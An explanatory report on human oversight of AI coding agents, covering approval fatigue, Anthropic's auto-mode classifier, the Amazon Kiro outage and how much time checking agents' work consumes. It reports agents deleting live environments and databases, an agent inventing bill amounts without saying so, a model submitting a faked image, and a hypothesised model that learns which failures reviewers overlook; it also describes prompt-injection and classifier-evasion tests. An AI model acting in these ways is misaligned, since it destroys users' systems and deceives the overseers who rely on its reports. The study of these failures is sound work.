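A second reviewer is most useful when it notices different things from the first, but people were less likely to stop the commands that the classifier missed than those it blocked. They stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier also blocked, about 15 per cent, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, about 5 per cent. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Six is a small number, but it suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

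Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains the difference, but Anthropic does not state how the vendor chose when to plant the command. Testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more careless people to begin with.

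Fatigue does not explain most of the misses, even if it explains the whole decline. If every tester had stayed as alert as the early ones, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and more than four in five would still have got through. Reducing the number of prompts can therefore prevent only a small share of the misses, at least if these testers resemble real users. Preventing the rest requires better information in the prompt, more skill, or a reason to care.

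If the costs are still €5 and €100, the threshold from the previous section's formula falls to about 0.63 at a catch rate of 13.6 per cent and to zero at 5 per cent, where asking is never worth the money. The real threshold for a dangerous command would be higher, because a glance at a prompt costs far less than €5 and a deleted database far more than €100. The formula also leaves out fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that a system that sends the reviewer more actions can be less safe than one that sends fewer. This result comes from a simulation, but the testers' catch rate did fall from 17 to 5 per cent, as one would expect if reviewers tire.

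### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells the agent, built the classifier and paid for the study, and it had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were probably less careful than programmers doing ordinary work because they had no project of their own to lose, although knowing that someone was judging their work may have made them more careful. Even so, programmers guarding their own files would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier.

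The classifier's 89 per cent deserves more doubt, because the planted commands were "clearly dangerous" and real overreach is usually less clear-cut. An earlier version caught 83 per cent of the 52 real cases. A catch rate also means little without the number of false alarms, since a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent comes from its own employees' work, and the company gives no corresponding figure for the harmless commands in the testers' sessions. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10 per cent of its sessions included at least one block, but that count includes both justified and mistaken blocks.

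Some outside evidence also suggests that human approval is a weak safeguard. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the interview and survey study from the first section, describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote a policy in advance stating which consequences they would accept. People had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped. Surprisingly, the policies blocked less overreach than either form of action-by-action review. In the previous section, agents that received a clear written policy followed it almost perfectly, so the weak point may be the people who write the policies. The broad allow rules in many settings files also suggest this.

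In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison, who has written for years about the security of such tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation. He is most worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material that it reads, such as a web page.

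Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this by trying 72 such scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly as well in bypass mode, where only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded on average. The models therefore provided almost all of the protection in this test, and the result reveals little about what auto mode adds. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier harder by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic had improved it. Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on any reviewer, human or machine.

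### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in ordinary use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

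Users chose their own modes, which weakens the comparison. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Anyone who followed that advice did their most dangerous work in manual mode, and mistakes in that work are the most likely to count as serious. Manual approval could then have the higher rate of harm even if it were the safer mode for any given task. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. If the safety systems flag auto-mode sessions for milder reasons, that alone would lower the auto-mode percentage. The result is consistent with the planted-command test but would not be convincing on its own.

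The same problem affects the claim about output. Among teams and enterprises that adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged. Programmers who delegate a lot may both prefer auto mode and submit more changes anyway. Only a controlled study, like those discussed later for programmers' speed, could show whether auto mode causes the increase. If it does, the time colleagues spend reviewing the extra pull requests offsets some of the time saved on prompts.

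That may be a good trade. Reading a finished change is closer to judging a plan than to judging a command, and people are more willing to reject plans than commands. But reviewing changes does not cover everything. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents from various companies. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often, perhaps because the heaviest users hear about more incidents. The survey relies on self-reports, but few people have a motive to exaggerate their carelessness.

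### What experienced users do

Six months before the change of default, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that experienced users of Claude Code were more likely to let it approve everything automatically, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. The paper counted interruptions per turn, the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users around 9 per cent.

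Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. In the terms used earlier, they move from in the loop to on the loop. The company concludes that laws and standards should not require a person to approve every action, and should focus instead on whether people are in a position to intervene when it matters.

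These numbers may not mean that experienced users supervise more closely. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and they still left about 91 per cent of turns alone. The rate is also measured per turn, so if an agent with automatic approval does more in each turn, interruptions per action may have stayed level or fallen. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction whatever the method.

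Anthropic had Claude sort a large sample of interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions show that people were watching and wanted a good result, but not that they would notice a dangerous command. Showing that would take a version of the planted-command test for people who monitor, and Anthropic has not published one.

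Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it paused more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic presents this as a useful kind of oversight but concedes that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The experiments in the previous section support that caution.

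### Whether supervising weakens the supervisor

The testers got worse within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage also builds up over months, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they expect skills to fade without use, and they count critical thinking among those skills.

Unlike the automation in Bainbridge's plants, models are commonly trained and evaluated on signals from users, including whether users approve. Tired users approve plans that are easy to skim and sound confident. If the developer counts these approvals the same as those alert users give to good plans, training will favour confident, skimmable plans, which make the next user less likely to look closely. This happens whenever approval stops reflecting careful judgement, even if no one intends it. In a worse case, a model learns which failures people tend to overlook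 and limits its own failures to those kinds.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Several studies find that people who rely heavily on AI think less critically, but much of this work concerns chatbots and students' essays, and some of the evidence on coding agents is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a deployed system. Anthropic's August study supports them on fatigue but does not address long-term loss of skill, because it observed each tester only once. Experienced users interrupt more often, which is mild evidence against a simple decline.

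Some of their proposed remedies are changes to the software. It could ask users to record their own decision before they see the agent's, or to state the assumption behind their approval when the stakes are high. It could also have users review finished units of work instead of each small step, and leave anything that requires no judgement to automatic checks. Other remedies fall to employers, who could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also drop targets that reward sheer output, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

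Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them, and giving those who don't a break or retraining. Anthropic's vendor ran a similar test on 1,053 people. A company that did this routinely would know its own reviewers' catch rate and would not have to rely on one from paid testers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the practice is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results against staff, and that people may learn to pass the test without reviewing any better.

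For programmers, breaks and rotation would address the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, which is the smaller part of the problem. Extra friction could backfire, because people who find the prompts tiresome can switch them off, as already happened in a quarter of sessions. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike the designs that most reduce overreliance. Reviewing larger units looks more promising, given how readily people reject plans. It also suits what developers ask for. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, over half of the answers were firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

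Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will cope with agents, because a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They accept that better explanations and logs will help, but not that these will solve the problem. Explanations can be wrong or can increase unwarranted trust, and reading them takes attention that users are already running out of. The researchers also argue that nobody has shown models to be reliable enough to make oversight unnecessary, and that training such models may itself depend on the judgement of worn-out reviewers.

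Auto mode is a harder case for them than any of these objections. It reflects their diagnosis but mostly removes the person, whereas they wanted automatic checks to supplement human review. On the planted commands, removing the person was plainly the better choice. If they are right, the drawback will appear when auto mode falls back to human approval. After three blocks in a row, a programmer who may not have read a command for weeks must judge one that the classifier has flagged as dangerous. The programmer may give such a rare prompt full attention, or may approve it to get the agent moving again, which also turns auto mode back on. These are the prompts for which Anthropic still relies on a person, and it has published no catch rate for them.

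### Who answers for an approved command

In August 2026, Anthropic's security documentation made users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. That same month, the company published evidence that reviewers miss about six in seven dangerous commands. People can still be accountable for a task that most do badly, but making users responsible for review offers little protection if hardly any of them can do it well.

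Bypass mode is more straightforward because users give up the permission checks knowingly. The first time they start an interactive session with it enabled, they see a warning and must accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without those checks. If they decline, the program closes.

In auto mode the user reviews almost nothing, so a duty to review actions before approving them covers very little. Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace human review of sensitive operations, so the user has to recognise those operations in advance. An employer that could turn auto mode off but leaves it on has also made a choice. Anthropic made one when it wrote the classifier's rules and set the default, and for a programmer who has never opened the settings, that was the only deliberate choice anyone made. How a company divides the blame in practice became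 clearer after a 2025 cloud outage at Amazon that involved its own coding agent, Kiro.

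## Amazon's 2025 cloud outage: who answered for an agent's change

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. They said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which the system ran, and that a service for customers was down for 13 hours. The newspaper published their account in February 2026 as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem, but its public account is a short statement that disputes the newspaper's explanation.

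### Two accounts of one outage

In that statement, Amazon confirmed an "extremely limited event" affecting AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer contacted the company about it. The region was in mainland China, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. The Financial Times agreed that the outage was far less severe than the 15-hour AWS failure of October 2025, which took ChatGPT offline.

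The disagreement is about the cause. Amazon told the newspaper that this was "user error, not AI error" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. In a later statement it blamed a misconfigured role, but did not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. On these accounts the outage had two causes, the engineer's excess access and the agent's choice of repair, and each side emphasises one. Narrower access would have blocked the deletion, and a different repair would have avoided harm that day despite the excess access.

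Amazon is right that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action", since a person with that access could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer who knew the system might well have looked for a less destructive repair first. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and it published no figures that would let others check.

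The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times of an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon first replied that the disruption had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS. Amazon therefore denied that the event had affected AWS, but did not rule out that an AI tool was involved.

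### How the agent got its operator's permissions

Cloud systems control access through roles, and anyone or anything working under a role has that role's permissions. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. Engineers would normally need a second person's approval for changes of this kind, but those involved in the two incidents did not.

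The invoice agent from the first section could fail in the same way. Suppose the agent uses the clerk's bank login, which allows payments of up to €100,000. The company has told the agent to stop at €1,000, but the bank has no record of that limit. If the agent misreads its instructions and sends €60,000, the bank sees an ordinary payment by an authorised clerk.

The change in the December incident could have required two approvals, one from the engineer running Kiro and one from a colleague. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack, for its article *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, that users configure what it may do, and that this engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Those permissions explain how the change could go ahead without a colleague's approval. The engineer may have approved the deletion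 when Kiro asked, or may have turned the requests off. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the requests were off but doesn't establish it.

Excess permissions are an old problem in computing, where people often have more access than they use. They are more dangerous when an agent has them, because it may try any route the system allows, including one its operator would never have considered. The danger grows as people watch the agent less. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system released eight months after the outage, in which several Kiro agents can investigate incidents and carry out migrations without active supervision.

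### Moving approval outside the agent

One remedy is to move the approval step out of the agent's own software. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) propose a separate service that all of a company's agents would use. An agent sends it a request with the state of the task, the proposed action, its confidence and any constraints. The service identifies who has the authority to decide, contacts them and returns their answer. The company can then set its approval rules once and send requests to someone other than the engineer who started the job.

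In this design, the agent's workflow still has to call the service, and it won't do so for a deletion unless someone has listed "delete an environment" among the conditions for a call. The protection is stronger when the live system blocks the command until it is approved. Anthony (2026), in *Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says*, reports a similar view from Josh Epstein of the software company Coder, who wants governance in a layer that agents cannot touch. Coder has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the December incident supports it.

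Cheng and Cheng also suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show which decisions a company can safely automate. That inference is risky if people approve by reflex, as Claude Code's users often seem to. Kiro's users behave similarly. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that they approved 97.1 per cent of its requests in a one-week sample, and that 13.4 per cent of sessions began with approvals switched off.

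In November 2026 Kiro gained an optional reviewer, a language model that checks actions the user's rules do not cover and allows them, blocks them or refers them to a person. When Amazon's own staff used Kiro, about 30 per cent of its actions went to the reviewer, which referred about 2 per cent of those to a person, or roughly 6 of every 1,000 actions overall. Giri and Raina point out that the review does not limit what a command can reach once it runs. Kiro offers a sandbox for that, in which the operating system restricts what the agent's commands can reach.

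The team that runs Kiro's servers restricts access more directly. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms with read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, so it could not delete an environment in them. Reading information made up 96.9 per cent of its actions. In one case it posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the engineer on call decided what to do about it. Somarouthu chose the example, so it does not show how much time the agent usually saves.

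### The dispute over senior approval

After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack noted that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Three months later, a similar question arose in Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS.

Amazon's retail website had several serious failures in early March 2026, one of which stopped customers from checking out for nearly six hours. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then described a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". According to the newspaper, it also required junior and mid-level engineers to get senior approval for any AI-assisted change.

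Amazon denied this. It said that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, that only one of the incidents involved such a tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In the one incident involving an AI tool, according to Amazon, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Some of the disagreement comes from how changes are categorized. If an agent recommends a change and an engineer makes it by hand, the change is AI-assisted but the code is not AI-written. The wiki incident may have been of this kind, and a rule about AI-written code would not have covered it. The accounts of the approval rule are harder to reconcile. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes reports of a temporary regime for about 335 critical retail systems, with additional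 approvals and more documentation for important changes. Both these reports and Amazon's denial could be true if the regime applied to every change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved. But that would not explain why the newspaper found a rule about AI and seniority in the note.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the note's reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting, citing the Financial Times as having seen both versions. An editor may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which.

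### Four candidates for accountability

Accountability is simple when one person makes all the decisions. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026), Nolan describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev's Claude Code agent erased his website's live database after a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev had given the agent its access and let it make the changes from start to finish. He recovered the data with help from AWS and publicly blamed his own over-reliance on the agent. At Amazon, several people were responsible for deciding what the agent could access and do.

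The engineer started the agent and could have watched it. The term "user error" refers to this person, and the nearest operator often gets the blame, as in the Uber and Tesla crashes discussed later. How much blame the engineer deserves depends on whether they knew that the permissions were broader than "expected", which Amazon has not disclosed. If they knew, letting the agent run unattended was reckless; otherwise, they had good reason to think that a colleague would have to approve anything drastic.

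Amazon attributed the outage to a misconfigured role. If that is right, whoever set up or last reviewed the role was at least as responsible as the engineer. They may have been the same person, but large companies usually give this job to someone else. Whoever did it could have prevented the outage without knowing anything about AI.

Managers wanted four in five developers to code with AI every week and closely monitored progress, employees told the Financial Times. Amazon told staff that their usage would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched it anyway, Fortune (2026) reported. An internal leaderboard called Kirorank ranked employees by their activity on Kiro until Amazon closed it in May 2026. Some employees had been giving agents pointless tasks to raise their scores, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees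 gamed it with pointless tasks*. In 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, one employee described cheating after managers had complained of too little AI use.

None of this shows that the target caused the December outage, since a developer can use Kiro every week and still read each request. The managers are therefore accountable for the general conditions, especially whether the people they encouraged to use the agent had enough time to review its work. Amazon has replaced the leaderboard with a count of AI-assisted code that reaches customers. This measures useful work better, but it also gives people a reason to rush the approval.

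The last candidate is Kiro's maker, which decided what the agent does when its operator's permissions allow a destructive action. It could have made Kiro ask for confirmation before deleting a live environment, whatever the settings. Amazon both made Kiro and employed the user, so blaming "user error" kept responsibility within the company, though it protected the reputation of a product Amazon sells. If Kiro had deleted a customer's environment in the same way, that explanation would have blamed the customer.

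Amazon answered publicly as a company. It explained the outage in general terms and announced peer review and staff training. Its statement did not name any individual or mention a penalty.

### What a decision record needs

A good record would settle most of these questions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that it must let someone follow a single action from the permission behind it to the repair of any damage and the chance to challenge it. A log of commands covers only part of that path. The Kiro outage shows how much can be missing:

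| Question | What the record should contain | What is public about the Kiro outage |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the action? | Who assigned the task, how far the permission went, and who approved the deletion | Engineers let Kiro make changes; nobody has reported whether one of them approved the deletion |
| With what information? | The request as the approver saw it, with the command, the system and the likely effects | Nothing |
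| Under whose credentials? | The role, the person who set it up, and whether the agent or its operator was using it | An engineer's role with broader permissions than expected |
| Could someone undo it? | The available backup or method of rebuilding, and how long it would take | The interruption lasted 13 hours |

Inherited permissions make the third question harder to answer. If an agent works under an engineer's name, the log may show only that the engineer deleted the environment. Giving the agent a separate identity, linked to the engineer who started it, would distinguish its actions from the engineer's. The record also has to keep earlier versions, as the edited briefing note shows, and people whose conduct is in question should not be able to change it.

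Such records seem to be rare, or at least rarely made public. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, points at which someone could stop the agent in 6, a means of recovery in 2, and a way to contest the action in 1. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have controls they do not publish.

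### A customer's claim against Air Canada

A customer who loses money does not have to find out which employee was at fault. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy, correctly stated on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

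In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

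Moffatt's claim, negligent misrepresentation, required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss. Moffatt did not have to show who had written the chatbot's answers or who should have checked them, though Air Canada could still have investigated its own staff or supplier afterwards. In the Kiro outage, by contrast, Amazon reported no customer complaints, and the public argument remained about causes inside the company.

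The decision has a narrow reach. The chatbot gave an answer and took no action. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the tribunal's reasons leave it unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of law that had dealt with pre-programmed tools. The tribunal also did not decide whether a company can exclude such liability by contract. Air Canada tried to rely on its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so that defence failed for lack of evidence.

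## Office and software tasks: how much time is left after checking the agent's work

Employers adopt agents largely to save working time, but checking the agents' work takes up some of the time saved. An agent may draft a report in four minutes, yet its supervisor still has to read the draft and may have to write the report again.

### A formula for the time saved

Suppose that a person needs H minutes to do a task by hand and R minutes to review an agent's version, and that a share w of the agent's results is acceptable. If the person redoes every unacceptable result from scratch, delegating a task takes on average

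R + (1 − w) × H

minutes. With H = 60, R = 15 and w = 0.5, that is 15 + 30 = 45 minutes, a saving of a quarter of an hour. Delegation pays off only if the total is below H, which simplifies to w > R / H. In the example, the agent breaks even when a quarter of its results are acceptable. The share of the person's time saved is w − R / H, here 0.50 − 0.25, or 25 per cent.

The formula ignores the time the agent takes, which doesn't matter if the supervisor has other work to do meanwhile. It also assumes that an unacceptable result is worthless. The supervisor can often repair it, in which case the repair time F replaces H in the second term. A 20-minute repair brings the average down to 25 minutes. But finding out what is wrong with someone else's spreadsheet can take longer than building a new one. If the repair takes 90 minutes, the average is back at 60 minutes and the agent saves no time.

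Missed errors make the time savings look better than they are. If the supervisor notices only half of the unacceptable results, she redoes a quarter of the tasks instead of half, and the average time per task falls from 45 to 30 minutes, but a quarter of the finished work is now wrong. A claim about saved time therefore means little unless it also states what share of the errors the supervisor caught.

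### OpenAI's calculation for professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same formula in *GDPval* to estimate how much time OpenAI's models could save skilled professionals. The estimate covers 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished result for each. Others in the same occupation then compared that result with a model's, without being told which was which.

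Their version of the formula adds the model's own working time. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and a reviewer needed 109 minutes to assess a result. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, so it was 90 times as fast as the expert if nobody checked its work. It won 39 per cent of the comparisons. With review and rework, the average task took about 360 minutes, which was only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. The break-even success rate was about 28 per cent, so GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5 per cent, would have slowed the expert down.

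These figures depend heavily on what counts as a success. Patwardhan and colleagues counted only results that the grader preferred to the expert's, and many employers would accept less. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 results that had lost and rated only about 29 per cent bad or catastrophic. Their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human version. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic results, at most 18 per cent of all tasks would need redoing, and the average time per task would fall to about 185 minutes. The saving would then be over 50 per cent instead of 11, a bigger change than the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

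The calculation does not account for serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. Experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that could injure someone. However, the review times came from people seeing each task for the first time, and a supervisor who set the task could probably check it faster.

Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who rejects poor results and asks the model to try again until one is good enough. With GPT-5, this raised the speed-up from 1.12 to 1.39. The calculation assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. This is too optimistic for tasks the model cannot do at all, where the retries would never end, and too pessimistic for tasks where the expert can see what went wrong and improve the instructions.

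### How the success rate varies by task

GDPval tested models from 2025, and success rates have risen a great deal since. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents completed tasks given to them by the company's researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention in October completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

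The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields from architecture to audio production. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025 and on 16.1 per cent by July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

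The table applies the formula to these rates, assuming that a review takes a quarter as long as the task. In GDPval, reviews took 27 per cent as long.

| Work | Success rate (w) | Time saved (w − 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, monitoring training runs | 79% | 54% |
| OpenAI, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 21% |
| Remote Labor Index, November 2026 | 41.3% | 16% |
| OpenAI, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 10% |
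| OpenAI, code that runs finished models | 25% | none |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | 2.5% | a loss of 22.5% |

A company that bought the same agent for every kind of work would save a lot of time on some tasks and none on others. Its average saving would depend mostly on which tasks the staff delegated. On the same assumption, OpenAI's researchers would have lost time in March by delegating tasks of four to eight hours.

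The savings for OpenAI are rough for other reasons too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier instalment from September, reports that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the success rates leave out tasks with unclear outcomes. It also reports that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An agent that fails to finish unaided may therefore need only a correction, which takes much less time than redoing the task, and in such cases the formula understates the saving. But someone has to notice that the agent needs correcting, and the time spent watching it counts as review.

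A company also can't easily hand the review to another model. Some agents on the Remote Labor Index already work with an AI critic, which examines the result as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. But when the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with AI ones, the AI evaluators overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked image. A reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry, which takes longer than looking at the image.

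Partial scores can also mislead. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on tasks from their workplace, the research institute Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average against a list of criteria. A report can meet two-thirds of the criteria and still be unfit to publish, so this score does not mean that w = 0.65. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that none of six models, including the newer versions of those two, met the institute's standard for employees.

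The cost of running the agent now matters too. In GDPval, an attempt by GPT-5 cost less than a dollar, compared with $361 for the expert's time. But by mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of model time a day at list prices, rising to $2,400 by October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. At this level of spending, saving an hour of someone's time can cost more than that hour is worth, unless the agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done.

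### Dividing a task by step

A success rate for a whole task can hide a single step that the agent nearly always fails. Suppose the 60-minute task consists of ten minutes of collecting files, which the agent does successfully one time in ten, and 50 minutes of analysis, which it gets right four times in five once it has the files. If the agent has to do both, it succeeds 8 per cent of the time. With a 15-minute review, the person then spends about 70 minutes on average, which is longer than doing the task alone. If the person collects the files and then spends ten minutes reviewing the agent's analysis, the average is 10 + 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 30 minutes.

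Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 freelancers with four agents on 16 office, design and programming tasks. One agent, Manus, failed a data-analysis task because it could not navigate the folders. In a second run, a person went through the folders and gathered the files. Manus then produced a correct spreadsheet, completing the analysis a reported 68.7 per cent faster than a person working alone.

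This figure rests on very little evidence. Wang and colleagues describe one such task and do not state how many they tried. Their study had only four data-analysis tasks. Agents got stuck finding files in 12.5 per cent of data-analysis cases, or two runs if the percentage covers all four agents on all four tasks.

It is also unclear whether the 68.7 per cent includes the time the person spent gathering the files, and Wang and colleagues don't mention any time spent checking the spreadsheet. On a 60-minute task, a saving of 68.7 per cent leaves about 19 minutes of work. Another ten minutes for gathering the files and ten for checking would reduce the saving to about 35 per cent. That would still be worthwhile, but Wang and colleagues knew which step to take over because they had already seen the agent fail at it, whereas a supervisor with a new kind of task has to guess.

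One suggested rule of thumb is to give agents the steps that an ordinary program can carry out reliably, such as cleaning a large spreadsheet, and to leave people the steps that depend on seeing, such as reading amounts from a scanned bill. In one test, an agent that could not read scanned bills invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. An accounts clerk could detect this only by opening the bills and comparing the numbers, which is most of the original job. Checking then takes nearly as long as doing the task by hand, so even a very good agent saves little time.

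The freelancers were free to use AI, and their results support the same conclusion. Those who used it for single steps worked 24.3 per cent faster than those who used none, while those who had it do the whole task were 17.7 per cent slower, partly because they spent time checking and debugging. But only about a quarter of the 48 recordings involved AI, and three-quarters of those showed people using it for single steps, so the slowdown figure comes from about three people. Wang and colleagues also suspect that people who handed over whole tasks were less skilled to begin with.

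### A randomised trial with programmers

Freelancers who choose their own tools may also differ in other ways, and so may the Claude Code users who submitted about 25 per cent more changes with auto mode. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, dealt with this problem by running a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

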